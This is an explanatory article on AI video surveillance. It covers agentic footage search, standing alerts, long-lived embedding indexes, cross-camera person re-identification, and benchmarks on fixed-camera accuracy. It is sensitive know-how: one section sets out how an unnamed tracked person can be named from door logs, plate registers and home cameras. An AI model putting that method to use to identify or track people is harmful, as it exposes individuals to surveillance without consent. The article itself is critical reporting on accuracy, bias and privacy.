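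For the bag, an agent might proceed like this:

1. Search the north gate camera for a person putting down a bag, and find 14:32.
2. Read the events just before 14:32 to see which way he came from.
3. Search the same camera after 14:32 for a person picking up a bag.
4. Open the original frames from both moments and check that the bag is the same.

If step 3 finds nothing, the agent can try other words or a longer period. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes such a loop, in which the agent records its progress on each part of the question and revises its plan when evidence is missing or contradictory. To save computation, the agent in *Hierarchical Long Video Understanding with Audiovisual Entity Cohesion and Agentic Search* (2026) searches text before it inspects any images.

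AVAS explores several routes at once. At each step it can move to later or earlier events, search with new keywords or write an answer. Three levels of these choices produce 13 routes, each with its own answer. The system favours answers that recur when it repeats the reasoning, then uses a vision-language model to check the frames behind the two best answers. It correctly answered 75.8% of 120 multiple-choice questions about eight videos, each more than ten hours long.

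This takes far longer than a simple search. Yan and colleagues measured 0.44 seconds for the first retrieval, 102 to 174 seconds for exploring the routes and 50 to 85 seconds for checking frames. EGAgent takes two to three minutes a question. Exploring further can also reduce accuracy. On a smaller set of questions, adding a fourth level raised AVAS's exploration time from 90 to 370 seconds and lowered its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.7%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to irrelevant events among the results.

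Mistakes can also build up from one search to the next. If each of three dependent searches has a 90% chance of being right, all three are right only 73% of the time. EGAgent starts with an exact search of its graph and, if it finds nothing, widens the time window, then accepts partial matches, and finally ignores the type of relation. This is sensible with patchy data, but the answer may fit a looser question than the user asked. An investigator therefore needs to see the searches as well as the conclusion. NVIDIA's product displays the steps its assistant took. Deng and colleagues recommend that compressed records keep links to the original frames or time intervals, because errors in a summary can otherwise reach the answer.

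### Turning the search around

A standing alert reverses a free-text search by comparing new footage with a stored description. In the simplest version, the system embeds the description once, calculates its cosine similarity to each new clip and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Once a clip has an embedding, comparing it with 10,000 descriptions takes about 7.7 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second. Computing power therefore puts little limit on how many things an operator can watch for, although a low threshold would produce many false alerts.

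Checking footage more carefully takes more computing. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* compares two designs. In one, a detector and simple rules pick out possible incidents, and a vision-language model examines only those clips. This needs less computing, but the model never receives incidents that the detector or the rules missed. NVIDIA has tested this design with up to four streams at 30 frames a second on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, and warns that a busy scene can produce candidates faster than the model can check them. In the other design, the model examines every segment of the stream, which covers a wider range of events but needs more GPU time.

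A user can set up an alert with one sentence. In an example from NVIDIA's *Real-Time Alert Workflow*, a user asks the assistant to watch a warehouse camera for anyone without a safety vest. The assistant identifies the camera and the condition, then saves a rule that stays active until somebody deletes it. The guide also lists faults, including one in which the software records a valid "no" from the model as a failed check. NVIDIA's *VSS Event Reviewer* describes an older version of the product that shows the model's verdict to a user, who decides whether to act.

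A system must decide whether to send an alert before the later footage exists. *DriveStreamBench* (2026) tests this on driving video by requiring a model to either send an alert or give no reply at each step, using only the current and earlier frames. At 14:32 the man at the gate has only put down a bag, and he might be tying his shoelace. A search the next day can include the following ten minutes, but a live system must either send the alert early and risk being wrong or wait until he has gone. It must also not repeat the alert every second that the bag stays there. *InteractionBench* (2026) instructs models to speak only when a response is needed and not to report the same thing twice.

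The wording of the alert also matters. *OmniPro* (2026) separates events that a detector could find from conditions that require judgement, such as a speaker citing a statistic as evidence. It accepts a condition of the second kind only if nine out of ten people would pick the same moments, and it rejects "when someone gives advice" as too vague. "Behaving suspiciously", one of the requests that worried Stanley, would almost certainly fail that test, but an operator can type it into an alert as easily as "person without a safety vest".

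### An index that outlives the video

Suppose a system stores one embedding of 768 numbers every second, at 2 bytes a number. A day of video at 4 megabits a second is much larger:

index: 768 × 2 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 133 megabytes per camera-day

video: 4,000,000 bits ÷ 8 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 43 gigabytes per camera-day

The index is about 325 times smaller than the video. For a hundred cameras, a year of embeddings takes up 4.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk, while a year of video takes up about 1.6 petabytes. Dreamcatcher's much more detailed store of visual tokens takes up about 20 GiB a day.

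Real indexes vary in size. If ten people are in view all day and each gets an embedding every second, the index grows to 1.3 gigabytes a day, still about 33 times smaller than the video. Captions take up even less space. At 300 characters each, AVAS's 28,800 daily captions, one for every three seconds of video, would total under 9 megabytes.

An operator who deletes footage after a month to save space therefore has little financial reason to delete the index. Years later, the operator could still search it for things nobody had in mind at the time and get a list of cameras and times. A graph can also be used to answer questions. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025) builds one in a single pass through a video and doesn't process the video again to answer them.

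However, once the footage is gone, neither a larger model nor a person can check a match against the original images. The record of the man at the gate would be a similarity score or a sentence written by a small captioning model, and if it were wrong, he would have no recording to disprove it.

NVIDIA's search product deletes the embeddings in its index after 48 hours by default, though the operator can change this. Uploaded videos stay viewable after they stop being searchable. After a live camera is removed from the system, the entries already indexed from it remain searchable until they expire.

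## How is the same person found across cameras and days?

Re-identification links sightings of the same person across cameras or times, without needing the person's name. When the man who left a bag at the north gate walks through the station and out by the south exit, each camera he passes gives him a new track, which re-identification must then connect to the others.

### From one sighting to the next

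The system turns each track into an embedding, much as it does for text search, but with an encoder trained to tell people apart. Training uses many pictures of each person and adjusts the encoder until pictures of the same person get similar embeddings and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. To look for the man at the south exit, the system compares his embedding from the north gate (the query) with the stored embeddings from the exit camera (the gallery) and ranks the stored embeddings by similarity.

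As in text search, the ranking needs a minimum score, or threshold, in case the man never used that exit. In slides on face recognition, Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. That also applies here, since a low threshold links more of the man's real sightings but also adds strangers, while a high one leaves more of his sightings unlinked.

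Camera positions and travel times reduce the number of possible matches. Suppose the exit is 400 metres from the gate, a little under five minutes at normal walking pace. If the system accepts only people who arrive three to ten minutes later, and 2,000 people an hour use the exit, it has about 230 candidates instead of a whole day's passengers. It can also reject someone who looks identical but appears after 20 seconds. The rule fails if the man stops for coffee and arrives after the ten-minute limit. By the next morning it excludes nobody, so the system has to rely on whatever about him has stayed the same.

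### What stays the same, and for how long

Clothes and bags are the best cue for a few hours. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues note in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) that people usually keep the same outfit over short periods but may change it on purpose to avoid being followed. Some people wear the same outfit for much longer. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU attorney quoted in MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), gave the example of someone who often wears the same boots, coat and backpack in winter and so has the same profile day after day.

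Body shape and gait stay the same when someone changes clothes and can remain recognisable for months, though an injury or a heavy suitcase alters how a person walks. They are also harder to isolate. Pal, Huang and Chellappa (2025), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender*, note that pose, gender and body mass index often influence re-identification systems. Pose changes from one second to the next, so an embedding may partly reflect how someone was standing at that moment.

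Face recognition can work across a gap of several years. Grother's slides compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs, and for one of them, 48% of pairs of different people would have scored at least as high. However, NIST (2021) reported that algorithms missed more true matches as the gap between photographs grew. A camera on a station ceiling also rarely captures a good portrait.

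Vehicles, routines and companions can help a system recognize the same person over days or months. A man who catches the 8:10 train with the same child every weekday is easier to find even when he wears a new coat, because few other people fit the pattern. The system needs several days of footage to learn such a routine, so routines become more useful the longer an operator keeps the records.

### Accuracy with and without a change of clothes

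Researchers usually report two measures. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) takes the whole ranking into account. For a single query, the average precision is:

AP = (1/m) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + m/rₘ)

Here m is the number of correct pictures in the gallery, and r₁, r₂ and so on are their positions in the ranking. If the three pictures of the man come 1st, 4th and 10th, his average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3, or 60%. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries. This query counts as a success under rank-1, although strangers rank above two of the man's three sightings. Rank-1 is more useful when one sighting is enough, and mAP is more useful when an investigator wants to reconstruct a whole day.

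The best results are close to perfect when people wear the same clothes. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026), which uses a model that reasons about the pictures before comparing them, reports 96.5% rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501, a standard test set. Matching people who have changed clothes is much harder. Xiao and colleagues built one model for both cases by teaching it separate representations of a person's identity and outfit. For changed clothes, they trained it towards the average of the same person's representations in different outfits. *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2026) instead removes the part of each representation that encodes clothing. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) uses CHIRLA, a set of office recordings made over seven months.

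| Test set | Clothes | Rank-1 | mAP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Same | 96.5% | 92.5% | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| PRCC (221 people, 3 cameras) | Same | 100% | 99.5% | Xiao and colleagues |
| PRCC | Changed | 74.4% | 70.2% | *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* |
| LTCC (152 people) | Same | 89.2% | 75.4% | Xiao and colleagues |
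| LTCC | Changed | 53.6% | 27.2% | Xiao and colleagues |
| DeepChange (1,121 people, 17 outdoor cameras) | Mixed | 54.5% | 22.7% | Xiao and colleagues |
| CHIRLA (22 people, 7 indoor cameras), same session | Same | 76.1% | 69.2% | Dominguez-Dager and colleagues |
| CHIRLA, different days | Changed | 57.0% | 57.5% | Dominguez-Dager and colleagues |

DeepChange comes from a real outdoor surveillance system, so it is probably the closest of these datasets to footage from a city's cameras. The top result was right about half the time, and the low mAP means that many of the person's other sightings ranked far down the list. An investigator could find useful leads in such a ranking but could not treat it as a record of where somebody went.

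Good results on one test set also don't reliably predict good results on another. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues cite SapiensID, which reaches 72.6% mAP on PRCC with changed clothes and 17.8% on LTCC. They had this model and another specialist, DIFFER, rank the gallery separately. If both put the same person first, the system accepted the answer. Otherwise, a general vision-language model compared the query with up to 16 candidates and reordered the candidates. Average rank-1 accuracy rose from 51.4% for the better specialist to 64.4%, with no extra training on the office footage.

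That is a large gain, but the VLM's choices are inconsistent. In a version with six candidates, swapping the order of the two specialists' suggestions changed the VLM's first choice in 18% to 31% of the disputed cases. The office also had only 22 people to tell apart, and every person in a query was in the gallery. A railway station has thousands of passers-by, most of them irrelevant to the investigator's query. The effect on false alarms is calculated in the next section.

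### Finding a stranger from a description

An investigator who has no picture of a person may use text-based person retrieval, which ranks pictures of people by how well they fit a written description. The most common test set, CUHK-PEDES, has 40,206 pictures of 13,003 people, with descriptions that average 23 words according to *STaG* (2026). Models are tested on pictures of 1,000 people who were not in the training data.

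Rank-1 results on CUHK-PEDES have risen quickly. *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search* (2026) lists 44% for a method from 2020 and 64% for one from 2022. *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) reports 77.9%, with a correct picture among the top ten for 94.6% of descriptions. *ROGLE* (2026) reports 67.0% on ICFG-PEDES and 65.2% on RSTPReid. The test portion of RSTPReid has only 200 people, so a small gallery does not guarantee an easy test.

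These figures overstate how well a search based on a witness's memory would work. The descriptions in the test sets match particular pictures and mention many visible details, whereas a witness may remember a dark jacket and little else. People also describe some features of appearance inconsistently. If a vague description fits one person in 500, it will fit about 100 people a day at a station with 50,000 daily passengers.

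However, the description only has to find the first sighting. Once the investigator recognises the right man among the top ten results, they can use his picture to search for his other appearances that day, when he is presumably still wearing the same clothes. Plumerai offers the two steps as separate products, one that searches by text and one that retrieves every clip of a person the user selects.

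### Keeping one entry per person

Re-identification can wait until somebody searches. A system can also keep an entry for each person or object and update it as the video comes in. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, do this for video sampled at one frame a second. MEMO detects the objects in each frame, traces their outlines, and links an object to its position in the previous frame if the two regions overlap enough. It then updates the object's embedding with a running average:

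new entry = 0.3 × current embedding + 0.7 × old entry

The average reduces the effect of a blurred frame. Older frames also lose weight quickly, and everything from more than ten seconds earlier makes up less than 3% of the entry (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If the man puts on a red jacket in view of the camera, his entry soon describes a man in a red jacket.

MEMO splits the video into chunks wherever the scene changes. For each chunk, it stores a summary embedding and an entry for each object that is in view when the chunk ends or has been missing for no more than two frames. A man who crossed the picture and left a few seconds before the chunk ended may therefore have no entry, although MEMO keeps the frames that show him. When a user asks a question, MEMO scores each chunk by its summary and its best-matching object, then gives frames from the three highest-scoring chunks to the model.

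On StreamingBench, a question-answering test on streaming video, MEMO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.2% to 83.7%. A version that used only whole-frame embeddings reached 81.3%, so the object entries account for a small part of the gain. These entries do not yet follow anyone through a day. Li and colleagues list two open problems: linking identities from one chunk to the next and managing memory over hours or days.

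*FOLIO* (Fan, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) keeps a lasting entry for each object across video segments. Each entry has a fixed identifier, a name, aliases, attributes, and a dated list of where the object was and what happened to it. A VLM describes each new segment, and simple rules decide which entry each description belongs to. The rules treat an identical name as a certain match and a shared main noun, such as "cup", as weaker evidence. Conflicting colours can block the weaker matches. *Visual-State Graph Memory for Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) similarly keeps a lasting entry for each object, with a timestamped history of its descriptions.

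FOLIO's rules are better suited to distinctive objects, such as the only red kettle in a kitchen, than to people in a station. Like AVAS, it could merge two commuters in black coats, and it could create two entries for one commuter who changed coats. A fairly obvious next step would be to replace the comparison of names with re-identification embeddings, but the entries would then be subject to the error rates in the table above. A wrong merge is worse than a wrong search result because the system keeps adding later sightings to an entry that already mixes two people.

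FOLIO also writes fuller records about whatever users have asked about before, so the contents of its memory depend partly on what they ask. The same is true of a memory that protects often-consulted entries.

### How an unnamed track gets a name

Suppose that by Friday the system has linked 40 sightings of the man under the label "person 4817". It has no record of his name, but someone could learn it from any one of those sightings.

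One clear view of a person's face might be enough to identify them if an operator can search a collection of named photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police can compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs. Searches on this scale are technically routine. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says that NIST's largest test of mugshot searches uses a gallery of 12 million people.

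If he gets into a car instead, a license plate reader records the plate, and the vehicle register lists the owner, who may not be the driver. At work, he might open a staff door with his access card at 08:58. If three people went in during that minute, the door log lists three names, but he will probably arrive with different colleagues the next morning, and perhaps only one name will appear both times. A camera near his home could record him leaving by the same front door most mornings, which narrows the search to one household.

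The name then applies to all 40 sightings, including those from earlier in the week and those that show only his back. Software can make naming someone very easy. *PEARL* (2026) describes a video assistant that lets users define a person or object at any point in a stream. The assistant stores these definitions separately from the recorded clips and can search the clips for earlier evidence. A guard who recognises a colleague in one clip could supply the name without a database.

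Mistakes spread in the same way. If 39 links are right but the man getting into the car was somebody else, the system attaches the car owner's name to a record of another person's movements for the week. An investigator therefore needs to check the sighting that produced the name as well as the sightings that look incriminating. Removing the name later gives limited protection, because anyone with the same footage and door log can work it out again.

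### Tracking without face recognition

Software can track individuals without face recognition. Veritone, a US video-analytics company, advertises its product Track as a way to find suspects "without using biometric data", StateScoop reported in 2024. Users specify body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes or accessories, and the software builds a timeline of a person across different places and cameras. According to MIT Technology Review, 400 customers used Track in 2025, when it worked only on recorded video. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the idea began with the question of how to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The company has also offered vehicle tracking since 2024 (Biometric Update, *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*).

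These product accounts do not establish how accurate the product is. But the results on Market-1501 and PRCC show that matching people in unchanged clothes can work very well, and none of this matching requires a database of named faces.

A system sold as having no face recognition may still use faces, because body-matching networks usually receive a picture of the whole person, including the head. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) discusses an earlier study in which blurring the faces barely reduced accuracy. Five of that study's six datasets had no clothing changes, though, so the clothes may have made up for the missing faces. SapiensID uses the face whenever it is visible. Unless the developer blurs or crops out faces, "no face recognition" may mean only that the product has no separate face-search function. Similarly, a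 spokesperson said that Track's algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart but that users cannot search by it.

Some of the reassurance is justified. The Queensland University of Technology project page *Person Re-identification using Soft-Biometrics* says that height, hair, skin colour and clothing are not permanent or distinctive enough to identify someone uniquely. Without a face search, the operator cannot look up a passing stranger in a photograph database, and the system often loses track of people who change clothes. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, calls Track a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos. These limits protect an occasional visitor much better than a commuter who wears the same coat all winter and opens the same office door every day. A later section discusses whether the law counts such matching as biometric.

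### Errors differ between groups

Accuracy can differ between groups of people before any matching, when the system detects them. *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks* summarises a test of eight person detectors on street photographs. Six found people with light and dark skin equally well, but the other two were 28% and 31% less likely to detect darker-skinned people. If a surveillance system failed to detect someone, its index would lack both that person and any footage that might have cleared them.

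There is less evidence on body matching. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues describe a failure in which the VLM treated long hair as a female trait and moved correct candidates from ranks 2–4 down to 9–11. This shows that a guess about gender can override a specialist model's nearly correct match, but one example can't establish how often that happens.

Researchers have tested face recognition much more thoroughly. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system's false match rate was 2.5 times the median across ethnic groups for Indian faces and 0.3 times the median for White faces. The rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men. Among seven open systems, the highest group rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest on ordinary photographs, and 3.2 to 3.9 times the lowest at CCTV quality. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes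 that using a single threshold for everyone can produce such gaps, because scores are distributed differently in different groups.

The choice of threshold had serious effects in Britain. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the Police National Database's face search wrongly suggested a match. At a lower threshold, the rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about AI failures. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. According to Wilding and Boffey, police forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

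The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm and found no statistically significant bias in tests, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

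## How accurate are the models on fixed cameras and over long periods?

A system can track a man across a station and still misidentify what he did with his bag. High scores on ordinary video also don't guarantee good results from a station camera. Developers usually test video models on films, sports and home videos, where someone aimed the camera at whatever was interesting. A surveillance camera films from high on a wall, often with little happening for hours, and the event that matters may fill a small corner of the picture for a few seconds.

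### A test built for fixed cameras

*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and Clemson University, tested 17 vision-language models on eight tasks. It covers roads, warehouses and "smart spaces", where people's activity is less structured than in a warehouse. Most of the video is from cameras mounted 8 to 20 feet up and angled downwards, and some was recorded at night or in rain. No model had extra training for the test.

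| Task | What the model must do | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event verification | Judge whether a described event happens in a clip | 82.0 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Question answering | Choose one of four answers about a video | 78.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Locating events in time | Give the start and end of a described event | 55.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Dense captioning | List all the events, with times and descriptions | 37.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
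| Object localization | Draw a box around every object of a given type | 87.0 | Cosmos3-Super |
| Referring expressions | Draw a box around the object that a phrase describes | 77.2 | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Spatial pointing | Choose the object in a described position | 81.9 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tracking | Follow one object through eight frames | 76.0 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

All the scores are out of 100, but they measure different things, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a harder task. The images for referring expressions and spatial pointing come from drones and vehicles, and the tracking videos are simulated, so the other five tasks are the best guide to real fixed cameras.

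Event verification is the closest of the eight to a standing alert. It had 163 items, and the described event really happened in 104 of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised 91 of those 104 events and wrongly accepted 14 of the 59 that had not happened. The benchmark turns these counts into one score for "yes" answers and one for "no" answers, then averages the two:

yes: 2 × 91 / (2 × 91 + 14 + 13) = 87.1%

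no: 2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 14 + 13) = 76.9%

The average is 82.0. A model that always answered "yes" would score 39, so Gemini was clearly getting a lot of information from the video. But it wrongly accepted 14 of 59 descriptions of events that had not happened, a false positive rate of 24%, which is far too high for an alert that runs all day. Those descriptions were plausible, so the rate on ordinary footage should be much lower. With so few items, the score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 76.1, could be due to chance.

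Smaller models made different kinds of errors. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only 51% of real events and wrongly accepted 25% of false ones, while Cosmos-Reason2-8B recognised 71% but wrongly accepted 42%. Their overall scores were less than five points apart, so a buyer could not tell from those scores alone which model would miss more assaults and which would raise more false alarms.

Accuracy also varied by setting. Cosmos3-Super, NVIDIA's strongest model in the test, answered 76% of questions correctly in warehouses, 72% on roads and 55% in smart spaces. Bhat and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in smart spaces to human behaviour that is harder to interpret from the scene. Stations, shops and streets probably resemble the smart spaces more than the warehouses.

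The tracking results support the common practice of leaving tracking to separate software. Over about 3.5 seconds, the best vision-language models came within five points of specialist trackers, which scored around 80. Over 14.5 seconds, the specialists' scores stayed about the same, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 70.9 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66.3. Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 15.7, barely above the 13.8 scored by a box that never moves.

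### Right event, wrong time

Bhat and colleagues scored the timing of an event by dividing the overlap between the model's interval and the correct one by the total time the two cover. Suppose the man is at the gate for 40 seconds and the model places the whole visit 11 seconds too late. The two intervals share 29 seconds and together cover 51, so the score is 57%, close to the best average in the test. That average could come from many small errors like this one or from a mixture of near-perfect answers and complete misses, which would be much worse for an investigator.

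In dense captioning, models scored 54 to 64 for the wording of their descriptions and 33 to 39 for their timing. Bhat and colleagues conclude that models describe events correctly but misplace them in time. The gap between the scores is weak evidence for this, because one measures similarity of wording and the other overlap in seconds. The results for one model, Cosmos3-Super, are more convincing. It answered questions about roads nearly as well as questions about warehouses, but its dense captioning score fell from 40.6 in warehouses to 8.4 on roads. It apparently recognised what was in the traffic footage but could not divide it into events with a beginning and an end.

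Extra training has helped with other skills much more than with timing. Three of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Cosmos3-Nano, share a base but had progressively more training on physical scenes. From the first to the last, tracking improved by 26 points and object localization by 14, but locating events in time improved by under four and dense captioning by under two. Bhat and colleagues suspect this is because developers have plenty of images labeled with boxes but very little video labeled with precise times, though they have not yet tested this by training a model on such video.

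VANTAGE-Bench also compares its fixed-camera results with the same models' published scores on Charades-STA, which consists of home videos of scripted actions. With the same prompt and measure, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 61.2 on the home videos and 46.8 on VANTAGE-Bench. Part of that drop may be due to the relative length of the events rather than the camera's position. An event takes up much of the clip in the home videos, but is often a brief interruption of a long quiet period in the fixed-camera footage. The lower score is still the more realistic one for surveillance.

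An error of 11 seconds hardly matters to someone who will watch the clip, unless the order of events is in dispute, such as whether the man put the bag down before or after a guard spoke to him. Search systems can avoid much of the problem by cutting the video into short pieces and taking the times from the recorder's clock. AVAS captions three-second pieces, so the model does not need to judge when something happened to within a few seconds, but it still has to recognise an event from a very short part of it.

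The benchmark has no human scores yet, so nobody knows how closely two people would agree on when an event starts. The real footage comes mainly from San Francisco and Dubuque, Iowa, and none of it comes from eye-level cameras in shops. About a fifth of the material for question answering and locating events is simulated, because real collisions and industrial accidents are rare and hard to obtain. Bhat and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered some scores, and OpenAI has since released newer models. NVIDIA makes six of the 17 models and has an interest in the results, although models from Google or OpenAI led six of the eight tasks.

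### Loading or unloading?

*SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video search systems can tell apart actions such as loading and unloading a van, a distinction that can matter to an investigator. Some of the researchers work at Milestone Systems, which makes software for managing surveillance video. The team took clips from two research collections of surveillance footage, most of them 1 to 10 seconds long, and cropped each to the people and vehicles involved. Given one clip, each system had to rank the others so that clips of the same action came first.

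In the easier version, opposite actions such as loading and unloading, opening and closing a door, or turning left and right counted as the same action. The researchers ran 1,423 such searches over 9,882 clips, many of which showed people and no vehicles. The best system had a mean average precision of 38.3%, compared with 3.4% for a random order. It asked a vision-language model to describe each clip and then compared the descriptions. CLIP4Clip, which compares embeddings of the video directly, scored 36.6%.

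The harder version of the test contained only opposite actions, so a system searching for loading had to rank those clips above clips of unloading. A random order scores 50.3%. The best system, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.9%, and the others scored between 51% and 54%. Rabasseda and colleagues say people find these distinctions easy. The models' written descriptions often invented an object or an action, left out the movement, or reversed its direction. Raising the sampling rate from one frame a second to seven made no real difference, so the frames probably contained the information and the models failed to use it.

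The test used models from 2025 and measures how well they rank clips by similarity. A model that examines one clip and answers a direct question about it might do better. The result therefore applies mainly to the first stage of a search. A search for "man unloading a van" will return clips of men loading vans almost as readily, so a person or another system has to check which action each clip shows.

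Models can get even simple facts wrong when the footage is poor. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (September 2026) reports that models failed in one in four cases to identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. With an error rate that high, a model's summary can't be relied on to establish whether an officer drew a gun. Olga Russakovsky, the computer scientist who led the research, blames the training footage, which is staged, well lit and clear, while real body-camera footage is grainy, blurred and fast-moving. Wall-mounted cameras don't shake, so the one-in-four rate can't be applied to them, but bad light and small, blurred images of people are common in their footage too.

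### Several cameras at once

Most operators have more than one camera, and answering some questions requires footage from all of them. *CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 6,000 questions about video from two to eight cameras recording at the same time. The footage came from cars, robots, recordings of people doing skilled tasks, and MEVA, a large surveillance collection. Of the 6,000 questions, 2,250 were about MEVA footage. The models usually received 16 frames from each camera. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the multiple-choice questions about MEVA.

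| Question type | Lowest of 11 models | GPT-5.2 | Highest of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people or objects across cameras | 11.1 | 27.8 | 47.8 |
| Putting events in order | 7.4 | 21.9 | 83.2 |
| Where things are in relation to each other | 17.6 | 31.6 | 49.0 |
| What happened before, after or during an event | 23.3 | 23.3 | 60.0 |
| Which camera shows an activity best | 27.3 | 34.8 | 38.6 |

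Random guessing would get about a quarter of the camera-choice questions right, so even the best model did only slightly better than chance. The scores in the other rows are erratic. Qwen2.5-7B put 83% of event sequences in the right order, while the newer Qwen3-8B got 37% right, and one model scored far below chance. Software built the questions from existing labels, GPT-5.2 worded them, and no person checked them. Some of these scores may reflect a model's tendency to pick a particular answer more than what it detected in the video.

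Shah and colleagues write that surveillance footage produced the lowest scores in every category, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. On questions about what happened before or after an event, the best score was 60.0% for surveillance and 44.8% for driving. The safest conclusion is that these models, none of them among the newest, handled several feeds badly. The test is a poor guide to which model an operator should choose.

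Tiling all the cameras into a single picture for each moment also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on spatial questions about MEVA from 17.6% to 34.2%, but lowered its accuracy on the order of events from 83.2% to 70.9%. Counting accuracy remained very poor at 13.3%. To count people across cameras, a model has to recognise when different cameras show the same person. A system that first links people by re-identification and then counts the links would remove the need for the model to do this, but linking errors would carry over into the count.

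### From minutes to weeks

All of these tests use short recordings or a limited number of frames. VANTAGE-Bench allows at most 256 frames per question, which covers a little over four minutes of video at one frame a second. Three other benchmarks cover longer periods. Their scores are all out of 100, but the grading rules differ, so the useful comparison is between models and people in the same row.

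| Test | Footage | Length | Best AI score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Lifelong, Day | One playthrough of a video game | 23.6 hours | 64.3 | 98.7 |
| MM-Lifelong, Week | Camera worn by one person | 51.9 hours over 7 days | 36.8 | 96.1 |
| MM-Lifelong, Month | One streamer's live broadcasts | 105.6 hours over 51 days | 38.3 | 82.7 |
| StreamArena, past events | YouTube videos | 89 minutes on average | 51.4 | 80.7 |
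| VideoOdyssey, visual questions | YouTube videos, including films and television | 109 minutes on average | 56.3 | 84.4 |

MM-Lifelong covers by far the longest period. For *Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,289 questions and marked the parts of the video containing the evidence for each answer. To answer one question, a system must find every occasion on which the streamer sang a certain song on a subway, in several cities. The systems had to write their own answers, which another model graded from 0 to 5 against a list of required facts.

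The leading system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 42.3 overall, while people answered 88.5% of the questions correctly. Without the agent's tools, the same model scored 31.7 when it received a million tokens of video at once and 33.0 when it received about a quarter as many, so more footage did not help. AVAS achieved 75.8% on recordings of more than ten hours, but it had four answers to choose from, so its result is not directly comparable.

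Chen and colleagues divided the timeline into five-minute blocks and compared the blocks each system cited with the ones annotators had marked. Codex scored 52.3 on this measure and people only 38.4, yet people gave far better answers, so finding the right part of the recording was not Codex's main problem. In 29% of its errors, Codex had failed to check its evidence properly. Sometimes it interpreted the same frames in several conflicting ways and then gave a definite answer without resolving the conflict.

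Other systems more often lacked the evidence. Missing details caused about half the errors of the models that took in the video directly, and three quarters of those of two retrieval agents. A summary of a scene could be accurate and still omit the brief change that the question was about. Models that took in the video directly also confused similar occasions in 15% to 18% of their errors, finding a real event but the wrong instance. This mistake would be easy to make with a commuter who passes the same gate every morning, and hard to notice because the clip would look right.

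Chen and colleagues also warn that a gap in the record can be mistaken for proof that something never happened. If a camera was offline for an hour, a system that searches its index will find no one entering the building during that hour. The index needs to record when the camera was not working so that the system can report that the answer is unknown.

It is difficult to prove that something did not happen, even with a complete recording. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting how often a man appears in a video. The viewer also has to watch the parts without him to be sure that he is absent. On average, a person must watch 16 minutes without a break to answer one of the benchmark's 1,618 visual questions. People answered 74% of the counting questions correctly, compared with 35% for the best model and 25% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall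 score, 56.3%.

The top models in VideoOdyssey received 128 frames per video, or one every 51 seconds for a video of average length. No model could reliably count brief appearances from frames that far apart. A surveillance system that runs a detector on every second of footage would have much better data for counting, so the counting score reflects sparse sampling more than the limits of the technology.

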